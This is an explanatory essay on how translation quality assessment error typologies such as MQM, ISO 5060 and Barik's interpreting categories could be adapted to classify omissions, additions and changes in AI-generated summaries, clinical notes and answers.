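# Building error taxonomies for AI unfaithfulness from translation quality assessment practice

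## What translation quality assessment is and why it bears on AI output

Translation quality assessment is the practice of judging how well a translation conveys the original text and meets the requirements of whoever ordered it. Companies that buy translations use it to decide whether to accept a job, and developers of machine translation use it to find out whether a change to their system helped. Since the 1990s, much of this work has relied on lists of error types. A reviewer compares the translation with the original, marks each difference that matters, and labels it as, for example, something left out, changed or added. The name is not quite settled. *MQM Terminology*, a working glossary hosted by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), prefers "evaluation" because TQA also stands for translation quality assurance.

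Large language models now write other kinds of text that a reader can check against a source, as with a translation. The reader can compare a summary with the original article, a software-drafted clinical note with the consultation, or an answer drawn from a company's files with those files. AI researchers have made their own lists of the ways such text departs from its source, mostly under the heading of hallucination, which here means content that the source does not support. Translators have been classifying departures for longer, and have had to answer to paying clients, so it makes sense to ask whether their lists would also work for AI output.

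### The basic terms

Suppose a patient tells a doctor, "I stopped the aspirin in March because it upset my stomach," and software drafts the note "Takes aspirin daily. Stomach upset." The *source* is the text or data that an output should convey, here the conversation. The *output*, which translators call the target text, is the text being judged, here the note. The *annotator* is the person who compares the two and marks the errors, perhaps a nurse. A *span* is the stretch of text that the annotator marks, such as "Takes aspirin daily".

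An *error typology*, or taxonomy, is the list of error types that the annotator chooses from when labelling an error. A short one for clinical notes might contain only "left out", "changed" and "added". *Severity* is how much an error matters, and most schemes grade it as minor, major or critical. The false record of daily aspirin could be critical if another doctor relies on it when prescribing, whereas misspelling "stomach" as "stomache" would be minor.

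An output is *faithful* if it agrees with its source, whether or not the source is true, and *factual* if it agrees with the world. Suppose a patient says they stopped taking aspirin in March but really stopped in May. A note that reads "stopped aspirin in March" is faithful to the conversation but false, and changing the month to "May" would make it true but unfaithful.

The dominant framework for assessing translation quality is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a catalogue of error types with rules for severity and scoring. Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024), in *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*, point out that "accuracy" in MQM means correspondence between source and target, not factual correctness. Under the definition in W3C's glossary, the target text must reflect the meaning of the source "with nothing added, deleted, or changed", apart from differences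 that the specifications authorise.

MQM has a separate heading, verity, for how well a text fits its readers' world. *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM)* (Lommel, Uszkoreit and Burchardt, 2014) gives the example of a Chinese translation that correctly reproduces the phone number of an American hotline whose staff speak only English. The translation is accurate and fluent, but the number is no use to a reader who speaks only Chinese. Verity concerns suitability for an audience, so it is not quite the same as factuality, though the W3C glossary counts factual errors among the things that affect it.

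*Specifications* are the stated requirements of a task, and they determine what counts as an error. WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, runs competitions for translation systems submitted by research groups. For this year's main competition, WMT (2026) attached instructions to the texts, such as using a formal voice or following a glossary, and told participants that failure to follow them would count as a translation error. If the instructions asked for a formal voice, a casual translation of a casual source could therefore be wrong.

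### One grade or a list of errors

In holistic assessment, an annotator gives a text one grade, or one grade for each of a few broad qualities. In analytic assessment, the annotator lists the individual errors. A holistic annotator might give the aspirin note two out of five for accuracy, while an analytic annotator would mark "Takes aspirin daily" as a change of meaning and grade its severity.

Analytic and holistic evaluation are similar enough that one can be converted into the other. Lommel and colleagues start with a small analytic scheme that lists mistranslation and omission under accuracy, and style and grammar under fluency. They make it holistic by replacing the error types with questions about the whole text, such as how far it meets expectations for accuracy, each answered on a scale. The holistic version is much quicker to use, but it doesn't give the translator specific errors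 to fix, as the analytic version does, and that is the analytic version's main advantage.

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) goes further and argues that any score or ranking of translations already depends on implicitly identifying errors and other imperfections. On that view, a holistic grade summarizes errors that the rater never wrote down, and writing them down lets people with different priorities compute different scores from the same annotations. This seems mostly right, but a reader's overall impression can include things that no entry on a list captures, such as general clumsiness, so the list does not make the grade redundant.

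Industry clients had practical reasons to want the list. Lommel and colleagues note that most of them cannot read the language they are paying for. A bad translation exposes them to legal liability, extra support calls and damage to the brand, and they depend on reviewers to warn them. But reviewers disagreed, sometimes wildly. In the mid-1990s, an American translation company sent a Korean manual by a translator it trusted to an outside reviewer, who called it unusable and wanted it redone from scratch. A second reviewer called it excellent. Korean has several levels of formality, and the translator had chosen a moderately formal one while the first reviewer wanted a higher one. The company could not tell from either review whether the manual conveyed its source.

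Feedback in those years often consisted of remarks like "the style is off", and some translators suspected that clients used reviews as a pretext to push prices down. Both sides can check a list of errors that are each tied to a place in the text. The list does not resolve a dispute about formality, but it lets them see that formality is the issue.

### From the LISA model to MQM

Two industry bodies published lists of this kind in the 1990s. The Localization Industry Standards Association (LISA), whose members adapted software and documents for foreign markets, released the LISA QA Model. SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineering, produced SAE J2450 for automotive service manuals. By Lommel and colleagues' count, the LISA model had twenty-five error types and J2450 had seven. Reviewers counted errors, gave more weight to severe ones (a missing "not" in a critical instruction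 counted for more than a misspelt "receive"), and calculated a percentage score, which let clients set a required score such as 99%.

The percentages were hard to compare. The SAE committee claimed only that J2450 suited service manuals, but companies also applied it to other material, including marketing copy. Users of the LISA model added and dropped categories, so a translation that scored 99% under one company's version might score 93% under another's. TAUS (2015), an association of translation buyers and suppliers, complained that these models imposed one standard on all content and audiences, and that quality evaluation could cost up to 25% of a translation budget. TAUS had its own framework to promote, so the 25% figure may be too high.

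LISA closed in 2011 with a successor model still in draft. The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) continued the work in QTLaunchPad, a project funded by the European Union, and developed MQM there between 2012 and 2014. The developers first compared nine existing typologies and checking tools, which had 145 error types in total. Only one, adherence to prescribed terminology, appeared in all nine. Omission appeared in eight.

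The developers therefore gave up on a single correct list. MQM is a shared catalogue, with 114 error types in October 2014, from which each user selects the few that fit the job's specifications. The types form a tree, so a user can stop at "accuracy" or choose a more specific type beneath it. Two companies can choose different sets and still mean the same thing by "omission", and they can compare results wherever their sets overlap. This is probably the design's most useful feature for classifying errors in AI output, because a hospital and a news agency will also need different lists.

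TAUS had meanwhile begun its Dynamic Quality Framework (DQF) in 2011, with Adobe, Cisco, eBay and Google among the participants. TAUS started instead by asking translation buyers and suppliers what they already did, and its first list had six error types. In 2014 the reviewers of the QTLaunchPad project warned that two competing systems would confuse the market, and they recommended that future projects be required to integrate the two to get funding. By the summer of 2015, DFKI and TAUS had merged the lists into a typology of 50 error types. TAUS's *Everything You Need To Know About DQF* treats "DQF" and this harmonised typology as the same thing. The MQM Council, a volunteer group of specialists, has developed MQM since 2016. According to Lommel and colleagues, it has reworked the shared subset into MQM Core, a selection of the most widely used error types.

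### Machine translation research adopts the categories, then drops them

Researchers who build translation systems adopted error lists later. Before that, they judged each translation as a whole. In WMT's first campaign, in 2006, participants rated adequacy and fluency on five-point scales. From 2008 assessors ranked translations against one another, and from 2017 they scored each one on a continuous scale.

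Freitag and colleagues at Google tested how far those scores could be trusted. They took ten sets of English to German translations and ten sets of Chinese to English translations from the 2020 competition, including human translations, and had professional translators mark and classify the errors. WMT's assessors had ranked one of the three human translations into German last of the ten, but it ranked third based on the professionals' annotations, behind the other two human translations. In Chinese to English, the one human translation that WMT had scored rose from last to second, behind another human translation.

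Much of this correction came from using professional translators instead of crowd workers and other non-specialists, rather than from the error list. Freitag and colleagues also asked a separate group of professionals for plain grades from 0 to 6, and those grades also ranked every human translation above the machine translations. Error annotation widened the gap and showed which kinds of mistake lay behind it.

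The finding changed practice at WMT within a year. The metrics task, one of WMT's competitions, tests how closely automatic scoring programs match human judgement. WMT's *Shared Task* (2021) cited the weak correlation between its earlier scores and expert evaluation, and based the official results on MQM annotations. Rei, Mathur and colleagues (2021), in *Results of the WMT21 Metrics Shared Task*, note that the organisers acquired their own human ratings, unlike in previous years.

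That is no longer the case. For the 2026 evaluation, WMT took its human judgements from a protocol that has no error types. As *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the annotator sees several translations of the same document together, marks spans as minor or major errors, and scores each translation from 0 to 100. The data have a field for each error's category, but *In the Blind* (2026), which analyses the release, reports that it is empty on all 561,481 spans.

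The reason is mainly cost. Someone has to write the categories, train people to use them and pay for the extra time they take to apply. A competition that only has to rank systems can do without categories, but a hospital needs them to learn whether its software tends to omit medications or invent them. Most people who would build a taxonomy for AI output also need to know which kinds of errors a system makes.

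### Standards, and the step nobody has taken for them

The analytic method is now formal guidance. In February 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published the first edition of ISO 5060, on evaluating translation output. ISO (2024) covers human translation, machine translation that a person has corrected, and raw machine translation. It focuses on error types and penalty points, and on evaluation by people. In the introduction, ISO treats a translation as a product that must meet requirements and should be judged by comparing it systematically with the source in light of the specifications. This idea also makes sense for summaries.

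However, the standard does not make that substitution, and neither does the group most explicitly concerned with AI. W3C's *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Community Group* lists among its purposes keeping MQM up to date with generative AI, such as large language models. But it describes only translation by such models, not summaries or clinical notes. The drafts on its page are not W3C standards, and they date from 2018 and 2019, before the current models existed.

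Anyone applying the lists to AI output must first check whether the categories transfer. A translator should normally convey everything in the source, but a summariser has to leave most of it out, so "omission" cannot mean quite the same thing in both jobs. An answer based on forty documents may also have sources that contradict one another.

Translators' categories would add little beyond new names if they divide up errors in the same way as the categories AI researchers already use. AI researchers commonly sort hallucinations by whether the content contradicts the source or merely has no support in it. MQM's full catalogue has an entry for "MT hallucination", which Lommel and colleagues list as a kind of mistranslation.

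A taxonomy also needs categories that people can apply consistently. If two trained annotators use a label differently, counts of that label reflect the annotators more than the text. Translators have not solved this problem. Lommel and colleagues report that linguists disagree about where an error begins and ends, what type it is and how severe it is. They attribute this to the ambiguity of language, not poor training, and expect better agreement on longer samples. Zouhar and colleagues had separate sets of professional translators score the same English to Japanese translations without assigning error categories, and the paired scores still differed on average by between 13 and 20 points out of 100, depending on the set-up.

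## Deciding what the output must be faithful to

An annotator can only find an error by comparing the output with something else, so anyone building a taxonomy must first decide what to compare it with. Clients often want a translator to depart from the original, so even a translation can't always be judged against the original alone.

### Permitted departures

In W3C's 2018 draft of the MQM error types, the definition of accuracy allows for "any differences authorized by specifications", so the same difference can be an error in one job and correct in another. Keeping the source content can also be an error. In one of the draft's examples, the specifications required the translator to replace notices mandated by the FCC, the American communications regulator, with the CE notices used in Europe. But the translator translated the FCC notices, which made the text legally problematic in Europe.

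The rule works for other kinds of text too, provided someone writes the specifications. Suppose a hospital records a consultation in Spanish about a painful knee and orders three English texts from the recording. Among other things, the patient says "My daughter drove me here" and "Penicillin gives me a rash." The table gives a possible specification for each text and shows whether leaving out each sentence would be an error.

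| Output | Specification | Daughter sentence missing | Penicillin sentence missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full translation | Translate everything both speakers say, in order. Leave out only hesitations such as "um". Add nothing. | Error | Error |
| 100-word summary for the family doctor | Say why the patient came, what the hospital doctor decided and what happens next. Leave out everything else. | Not an error | Not an error |
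| Clinical note | Record symptoms, medicines, allergies and the plan under fixed headings. Leave out small talk. Write "not discussed" under any heading the conversation did not cover. | Not an error | Error |

The family doctor may well want to know about the penicillin allergy. If so, the specification is incomplete, and the hospital should add allergies to it before anyone counts errors. An annotator who marks the omission as an error before then is applying a private rule that the next annotator may not share.

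No specification can list everything, though. W3C's glossary defines a requirement as a need or expectation that is "stated, generally implied, or obligatory", so a translator who reverses the meaning of a sentence has made an error even if the specification doesn't prohibit it. Lommel (2013) gives a definition of translation quality, developed with the translation scholar Alan Melby, that includes the phrase "negotiated specifications", but someone who types "summarise this" into a chatbot hasn't negotiated any. Translators and their clients can also rely on decades of shared custom. Users of drafting software have much less of it, so it is probably safer for them to write down more of their requirements.

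Specifications can permit changes and additions as well as omissions. The clinical note is allowed to change "my knee is killing me" to "severe knee pain", and "not discussed" is an addition the hospital asked for. Specifications can also name a second text as the reference. In another of the W3C draft's examples, quotations had to match the 1957 edition of a book, but the translator used the 1943 edition. A hospital could similarly require drug names to match its approved list.

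### Source, instructions and world

An output can conflict with its source, its instructions or the world. Recording these errors separately helps because they need different fixes. If a 140-word summary conveys the consultation correctly but exceeds the length limit, it is faithful to its source and only needs to be shortened.

A false source is harder to deal with. The W3C draft gives the example of a text that says a car has a feature it lacks. Suppose an English manual makes this claim and the German translation repeats it. The translation is accurate, so MQM puts the mistake under verity, and an annotator can record it against both the original and the translation.

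If a translator quietly corrects a mistake in an English manual, that is an accuracy error unless the specifications allow corrections. It also leaves the manufacturer with two manuals that disagree and no warning that the English one is wrong. It is usually better to translate the sentence as it stands and report the problem, which the specifications can require. The same goes for AI summaries. If annotators mark a faithfully repeated mistake as unfaithful, developers will try to fix the software when the mistake is in the source document.

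An output can also contain a true statement that is absent from the source. For example, a clinical note drafted by software might say "No known drug allergies" when the patient has none but nobody mentioned allergies during the consultation. Hallucination researchers would call this statement extrinsic, because the source neither supports nor contradicts it. Checking it against the patient's actual allergies would find no error, but another doctor will take it to mean that someone asked, and the software might have written the same line about a patient who is allergic to penicillin. True additions are therefore errors in a clinical note, but they are mostly harmless in a chatbot's answer to a general question, because nobody reads that answer as a record of what someone else said.

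Missing content raises the same issue. If a translated service manual lacks a step that the original contains, MQM classifies this as an omission, under accuracy. If the original lacks the step too, the W3C draft classifies the gap as a completeness problem, under verity. The annotator can't tell which it is from the translation alone.

Despite its name, Verity is not a very good heading for factual errors in AI output. One passage of the W3C draft applies it to statements that "contradict the world of the text", which resembles factuality, but in later lists the category is closer to suitability for an audience. The W3C MQM Community Group's *MQM Top Level (2020-06-06)* (2020) has "Verity (Locale appropriateness)", with culture-specific references as the only type beneath it. Smartling's *What is MQM*, a help page from a translation software company, describes "Audience Appropriateness"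 as covering content that is invalid or inappropriate for the target place or audience. A taxonomy for AI output should probably give false statements their own heading, so that they aren't counted together with problems such as baseball metaphors that confuse German readers.

### Mixing up the source and the world

Researchers who test hallucination detectors often need thousands of labelled answers. A common way to get them is to have a model answer quiz questions and then compare each answer automatically with a short reference answer from the dataset. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, argue that this can measure the wrong thing, and distinguish two labels:

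- Under *reference faithfulness*, an answer is a hallucination if it contains any claim that the reference answer does not support.
- Under *factual correctness*, it is a hallucination only if it contains a claim that contradicts the reference answer, or a specific, checkable claim that is false.

The factuality and faithfulness labels differ when a correct answer adds something true that isn't in the reference answer. For example, one question asks which city the River Yarra flows through, and the reference answer is "Melbourne". A model replied that it flows through Melbourne, the capital of the Australian state of Victoria. This reply is factually correct, but it fails the faithfulness test because the detail about Victoria isn't in the reference answer.

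To see how much this matters, Valjakka and colleagues took 300 questions from TriviaQA (trivia), HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Three small models answered every question, producing 900 answers. One person labelled all of them for factual correctness and could search the web when the reference answer was not enough to decide. A second person independently labelled 300 and agreed with the first on 271. Seven LLM judges (language models prompted to find errors in other texts) then labelled the same answers under each definition.

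The first annotator had found no hallucination in 499 of the answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 flagged 381 of those 499 with the faithfulness prompt but only 76 with the factual-correctness prompt, although the number of hallucinations it missed rose from 4 to 47. Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model, did not improve with the factual-correctness prompt, missing 260 of the 401 hallucinations, up from 108.

The two prompts also differed in length and layout, so Valjakka and colleagues tried a short and a long version of each with another judge, GPT-5-mini. The faithfulness prompts wrongly flagged 266 and 317 of the 499 answers, while the factual-correctness prompts wrongly flagged 60 and 56, so the definition mattered much more than the length or layout.

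A further experiment tested whether the extra detail caused the false alarms. Valjakka and colleagues took the 140 answers that both annotators had passed and had a model delete everything except the part that answered the question, which left 138 pairs after two deletions went wrong. GPT-5-mini, using the faithfulness prompt, flagged 52.9% of the original answers and 23.2% of the shortened ones. Forty-five answers went from flagged to passed, and four went the other way. Elaboration therefore explains many of this judge's false alarms, but not all, since it still flagged 32 shortened answers. The percentages cover only answers already judged to be good, so they are not overall error rates.

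These false positives are mistakes only if the aim was to measure factual correctness, as Valjakka and colleagues acknowledge, so they don't show that faithfulness is a bad standard. The faithfulness prompt instructed GPT-5.4 to flag unsupported claims, and it mostly did. With the same prompt, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 flagged only 84 of the 499 answers, which looks better here but might be too lenient for checking clinical notes. We can't tell from this study, because nobody labelled the answers by hand for faithfulness.

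"Melbourne" is also a strange thing to be faithful to. It is an answer key that the model never saw and was not asked to convey, whereas a model writing a summary is given the source and asked to convey it. Even the factual-correctness label does not depend only on the facts, because an answer that contradicts the key counts as a hallucination even if the key is wrong. Anyone using a labelled dataset to test a faithfulness checker should find out what the labellers compared the answers with.

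### Does a hallucination have to be confident?

Researchers define hallucination in such different ways that their definitions do not settle which reference to use. Researchers studying generated text first used the word for content unfaithful to a source. Others later extended it to false statements about the world and to outputs that conflict with instructions, and some now restrict it to errors that a model states confidently. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) favour this last definition in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*. In their view, a model that answers "I don't know" may be unhelpful but has not hallucinated, because it has warned the reader.

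Kim and colleagues examined 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, published at five major AI conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. That figure includes definitions that required only plausibility, so the share that required confidence may be lower. Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 first authors. Of these, 23 said that hallucination should be distinguished from expressed uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work. The survey is small, and a paper about faithful summaries may have had no reason to define hallucination by confidence. Still, two papers that report "hallucination rates" may well have counted different things.

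Even if hallucination is defined as confident error, an annotator still needs a reference to judge what the output gets wrong. When there is a source, the annotator can compare how confidently the output and the source state a claim. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM questions about up to 300 documents on the American legal fight over TikTok. Twelve of the 40 answers contained at least one hallucination. This rate is only a rough guide, because one person annotated all the answers and the tools were versions from the summer of 2025.

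The tools seldom invented names or numbers. More often they added interpretations that the documents did not support, or dropped the attribution from an opinion. For example, one answer presented a senator's opinion about TikTok's dangers, given at a hearing, as an uncontested statement. This is unfaithful even if the senator was right, because the document reports that someone holds the view, while the answer asserts the view itself. Expressing too little confidence can also be unfaithful. If a patient says plainly that they stopped taking aspirin, a note that they "may have stopped" changes what they said.

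### When nobody can read the source

Translators' error lists do not transfer directly to the reasoning that many language models write out before they answer. If we treat this text as an account of how the model reached its answer, its source is the computation that produced the answer. That computation consists of operations on numbers, so an annotator can't lay it beside the text and mark what is missing, changed or added.

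Such an account can sound convincing and still be wrong. In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) cite earlier research to note that a model's written reasoning may not reflect the basis of its decision. Their own study instead tested whether writing out the reasoning helps models understand clinical text, and part of it measured how many of the medical concepts in that text also appeared in the reasoning. People can make that comparison because they can read the clinical text, but reasoning that reports every symptom correctly could still misstate why the model chose its answer.

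Experiments can indirectly test what a model's answer was based on. A researcher could add a hint to a question and see whether it changes the answer. If it does, and the written reasoning never mentions the hint, the explanation has left out something that mattered. But this finds only the omission of a hint the researcher added, so an annotator still lacks a complete source for counting other omissions.

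## The error categories translators use

Once an annotator knows the source and the specifications, they need a set of error labels. Interpreting researchers, translation companies and international institutions have all drawn up their own. Most of their lists share three broad classes of error, which are omissions, additions and changes. But they subdivide these classes quite differently, and some of the subdivisions only make sense for translation.

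### Barik's classes for interpreters

Simultaneous interpreters talk while the speaker is still talking, so they have little time to correct anything. For *A Description of Various Types of Omissions, Additions and Errors of Translation* (Barik, 1971), professionals, students and amateurs interpreted recorded passages between English and French. The paper classifies the ways an interpreter can depart from what the speaker said. The interpreter can omit material, add it, or substitute something that doesn't quite match. A substitution counts as an error only if it differs considerably from the original.

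The three classes have thirteen subtypes. In *Strategies and Errors in Simultaneous Interpreting*, Bozok and Kıncal (2022) restate the definitions and call the scheme the most comprehensive and most commonly used of its kind. The table illustrates the subtypes with an invented speech: "The committee rejected the new budget on Monday. It was too small. Members will meet again in Geneva."

| Class | Subtype | What the interpreter does | Example |
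|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Skipping | Leaves out a word or short phrase | "New" is missing |
| Omission | Comprehension | Fails to follow a passage and loses its meaning | "It was too small" is missing because the interpreter did not understand it |
| Omission | Delay | Misses new material while still finishing the old | The Geneva sentence is missing because the interpreter had fallen behind |
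| Omission | Compounding | Merges sentences and loses part of them | "The committee rejected the budget and will meet again" |
| Addition | Qualifier | Adds a qualifying word or phrase | "Firmly rejected" |
| Addition | Elaboration | Adds an explanation or detail | "Geneva, in Switzerland" |
| Addition | Relationship | Adds a connecting word | "It was too small, so members will meet again" |
| Addition | Closure | Rounds off a sentence after losing part of it | "Members will meet again soon", after missing the place |
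| Substitution or error | Mild semantic error | Mistranslates a word with little effect | "The group" instead of "the committee" |
| Substitution or error | Gross semantic error | Mistranslates a word and changes the meaning | "Approved" instead of "rejected" |
| Substitution or error | Mild phrasing change | Restructures the sentence but keeps the gist | "The new budget failed in committee on Monday" |
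| Substitution or error | Substantial phrasing change | Says something quite different that keeps some of the gist | "The committee was unhappy about money" |
| Substitution or error | Gross phrasing change | Fails to convey the message | "The committee has spent its budget" |

Comprehension and delay omissions are defined by why the interpreter left something out, which a transcript does not show. Two students in Bozok and Kıncal's experiment left out the first sentence of a speech. The speaker was clearly audible on the recordings, so Bozok and Kıncal blamed the students' comprehension or production. That is reasonable but still a guess, since technical problems could also have caused the omissions.

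An annotator would have even less evidence of why software made an error. MQM avoids the problem by treating an error's type and its root cause as separate attributes, according to W3C's glossary. An annotator can record that a symptom is missing from a clinical note and leave the developers to find out why.

Bozok and Kıncal's counts also suggest that the total number of omissions is a poor measure of skill. Four professionals and ten final-year students interpreted two speeches about Syrian refugee children. From Turkish into English, the professionals made 314 omissions (about 79 each) and the students 833 (about 83 each). These totals hide a larger difference in delay omissions, which occur when an interpreter falls behind. The students made nearly twice as many of these per person, though four professionals are too few for a firm comparison.

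Substitutions are also hard to separate from errors. Bozok and Kıncal argue that a gross phrasing change should count as an error, although its name doesn't contain the word "error", but they count it inconsistently in their totals for the professionals. They report that substitutions and errors rose from 169 into English to 195 into Turkish, but the first figure excludes 47 gross phrasing changes, while the second includes 36. With the 47 added, the total fell from 216 to 195.

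### Omissions that interpreters make on purpose

Gile (1999), in *Variability in the perception of fidelity in simultaneous interpretation*, reports strong criticism, some of it Gile's own, of how Barik identified errors and omissions. This criticism was part of a wider complaint that linguists and psychologists judged interpreters by norms that interpreters did not share. Some researchers had measured quality as the percentage of words correctly rendered and relied on their own intuitions about what was correct.

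Interpreters often depart from the speaker's words on purpose. Gile cites advice from Jones, an experienced interpreter and teacher in the European Union, that interpreters should sometimes leave out information to make a speech easier to follow, such as some announcements of what the speaker will say next. They should sometimes add information when colleagues who don't know the original language are interpreting from their version. An annotator who compares only the wording would record all of these omissions and additions as departures.

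To see whether this affected judgements, Gile gave interpreters and other people three minutes of an English speech about street children and its French interpretation, and asked them to mark errors and omissions. The interpreters were generally more lenient. The number of errors and omissions people marked did not clearly correlate with how faithful they rated the interpretation overall. The experiment used only one speech and one interpretation, and the interpreters may have been lenient partly out of sympathy for a colleague. Still, the results fit the complaint that counting departures is different from judging fidelity.

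Barik chose terms more carefully than the criticism might suggest, reserving "error" for serious substitutions and treating omissions as one kind of departure from the original. Problems arise when someone adds up the departures and treats the total as a score.

Later researchers responded by comparing meaning instead of words. Gile gives the example of Tommola and Laakso, who in 1997 split speeches into single claims, called propositions, and gave more weight to the important ones. In the invented speech, the rejection of the budget could count for more than the day it happened. This method is closer to what an annotator of AI summaries needs, but someone still has to decide which claims matter, and that depends on the specifications.

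Condensing is riskier in a hospital. In *Errors of medical interpretation and their potential clinical consequences*, Flores, Abreu and Barone (2012) compared professional interpreters, ad hoc interpreters (people without the training who step in, such as relatives) and consultations with no interpreter. As the title indicates, the study considered what an error could do to the patient as well as whether it occurred. Leaving out a greeting and leaving out a drug allergy are both skipping omissions in Barik's scheme, so a hospital that counted errors only by type could not distinguish them.

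### The accuracy types in MQM

Most of MQM's types describe errors in the translated text, and an annotator can usually apply them without guessing the cause. The W3C MQM Community Group's *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Issue Types* (2018) lists seven types directly under accuracy and eleven more specific ones under those. The table covers the types most relevant to AI output, plus "untranslated". Suppose the correct English translation of a Spanish hospital record is "Dr Lee gave the boy 5 mg of morphine at 4:40 PM for severe pain."

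| MQM type | Meaning | Incorrect translation |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | The output contains content that is not in the source | "… for severe pain, and he slept well" |
| Omission | Source content is missing from the output | "For severe pain" is missing |
| Mistranslation | The output changes the meaning of source content | "For severe nausea" |
| Mistranslation: number | A number does not match | "50 mg" |
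| Mistranslation: entity | The name of a person, place or other entity does not match | "Dr Lam" |
| Mistranslation: date/time | A date or time does not match | "4:40 AM" |
| Over-translation | The output is more specific than the source | "Injected the boy with" instead of "gave the boy" |
| Under-translation | The output is less specific than the source | "A drug" instead of "morphine" |
| Untranslated | Content stays in the original language when it should not | "For *dolor intenso*" |

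Mistranslation has six other subtypes, including three that could occur in an English summary of an English document. An *ambiguous translation* makes a clear source unclear. In the W3C draft's example, a text that highly recommends someone becomes "I cannot recommend this too highly", which could also mean the opposite. A *unit conversion* error is a mistake in converting a measurement to another unit, and a *technical relationship* error misstates how the parts of a technical system relate.

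The other three subtypes mostly apply only between two languages. A *false friend* is a word that resembles one in the other language but means something else, such as Spanish *embarazada*, which means "pregnant", not "embarrassed". An *overly literal* translation follows the original too closely. *Should not have been translated* covers content, such as a product name, that should have been left unchanged. Two further accuracy types are specific to translation and software: a stored translation of an identical sentence that is wrong in its new context, and a missing variable, such as the placeholder for a customer's name.

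*Benchmarking GPT-4 against Human Translators* (2024) gives examples from actual translations. One system translated "It has to be done by the book" word for word into French, where the idiom does not work, and the study classed this as mistranslation. Another wrote "all the changes" in Spanish where the English had only "the changes", and the annotator marked the single extra word "all" as an addition.

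The same study has a separate type, "MT hallucination", for gibberish, repetition or content unrelated to the source. For instance, a sentence telling customers they could send a follow-up email became "please let me know if you have any other questions". The translation is fluent and polite but omits the information about email. With only the ordinary types, an annotator might record both an omission and an addition.

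*Critical error categories and examples*, from WMT's 2021 competition, uses "hallucination" more broadly. In one example, a system translated "What is the problem?" and added "Not enough sex?", which any of the other lists would call an addition. The document labels missing content "deletion" and changed content "mistranslation", so it has the same three classes as the other lists, under different names. Its deletion example is a translation that removed an obscenity from an angry message, making it more polite but less faithful to the original.

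The main accuracy types have changed little since the 2018 draft. Lilt, a translation software company, still lists addition, omission, mistranslation, over-translation, under-translation and untranslated in its documentation. "Should not have been translated", formerly a kind of mistranslation, is now a separate accuracy type called "do not translate". New kinds of mistranslation include MT hallucination and unjustified euphemism. Outside accuracy, "fluency" is now "linguistic conventions", and "verity" is now "audience appropriateness".

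Some users also define accuracy more narrowly. Smartling's version requires the translation to match the source's "propositional content", meaning its claims rather than their wording. This definition suits AI summaries and clinical notes, which have to reword most of what they convey.

### ISO 5060 and the Geneva framework

ISO's *Translation services* (2023), the final draft of ISO 5060, defines an error as a "failure to adhere to translation project specifications". The draft also has a "neutral item", a note that draws attention to something without calling it an error. Neutral items would be useful for AI output because an annotator could flag a permitted omission that looks risky without adding it to the error count. The standard does not apply to interpreting, where Barik's scheme originated.

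Slator's *New ISO Standard 5060 Focuses on Human Evaluation to Ensure Translation Quality* lists the published standard's seven main error categories: terminology, accuracy, linguistic conventions, style, locale conventions, audience appropriateness, and design and markup. The working group matched them to the top level of MQM, and each has several subcategories. A hospital that used only the main categories could count its software's accuracy errors, but couldn't tell whether the software was losing content or inventing it. Balbo's *ISO 5060:2024* notes that companies can adapt the standard but can't be certified for following it.

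An evaluator can also give some subtypes more attention than others. *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* (2025) combines ISO 5060, MQM and Japanese industry guidelines, and recommends prioritising mistranslation over over-translation and under-translation. This might be sensible for ordinary business translation but would probably be a mistake for clinical notes. If a note records a patient's crushing chest pain as "some discomfort", it is less specific than the source, and the difference could affect treatment.

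The University of Geneva developed another scheme for legal translation in international institutions. Prieto Ramos (2023), in *Framework for Translation Quality Metrics*, sorts fourteen error types into three categories, and five of the types concern accuracy:

- unjustified omission
- unjustified addition
- opposite meaning
- incorrect data, such as a wrong figure, date, name or reference to a law
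- other incorrect meaning or inaccuracy

The word "unjustified" is useful because it reminds the annotator to ask whether the specifications or the purpose of the text allowed the departure. "Opposite meaning" has no direct counterpart among MQM's accuracy types. One of the framework's examples of this category comes from the definition of entities covered by a legal act. The source said "organised on a for-profit basis", but the Spanish translation said the entities were not for profit. MQM would class this as mistranslation, together with much smaller changes of meaning.

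Reversals, such as the false record of daily aspirin, should probably have their own error type in AI output too. They can be dangerous, and they are easier to define than most changes of meaning, though not always easy to spot. Each one still needs a severity grade, because a reversed statement about where someone parked might not matter.

Prieto Ramos notes that incorrect data usually needs only a minor correction to an overlooked detail. But one of the framework's examples of a critical error is a sum of interest to be reimbursed, which was changed from $870,941 to $870.94 million. Such errors are fairly easy to check for automatically, since software can compare every number in the output with the source. That may be a better reason to give them a separate type than any assumption about how serious they are.

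### Where the schemes disagree

All five schemes in the table below record missing and changed content separately, and all but RATE have a separate type for additions. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026) presents RATE as a simpler alternative to MQM. The other new scheme, from *Multi-Dimensional Machine Translation Evaluation* (2024), adapts MQM for Korean. Where a scheme has no type for vagueness or excess detail, the table gives the type whose definition seems to fit best.

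| Scheme | Missing content | Changed content | Extra content | Too vague | Too specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barik | Omission | Substitution or error | Addition | Skipping omission if a word is missing, otherwise a semantic error | Qualifier or elaboration addition |
| W3C MQM Community Group, 2018 | Omission | Mistranslation | Addition | Under-translation | Over-translation |
| Prieto Ramos | Unjustified omission | Opposite meaning, incorrect data, other incorrect meaning | Unjustified addition | Other incorrect meaning | Other incorrect meaning |
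| *Multi-Dimensional Machine Translation Evaluation* | Omission | Mistranslation | Addition | Mistranslation | Mistranslation |
| Popov and colleagues | Omission | Mistranslation | Overtranslation | Undertranslation | Overtranslation |

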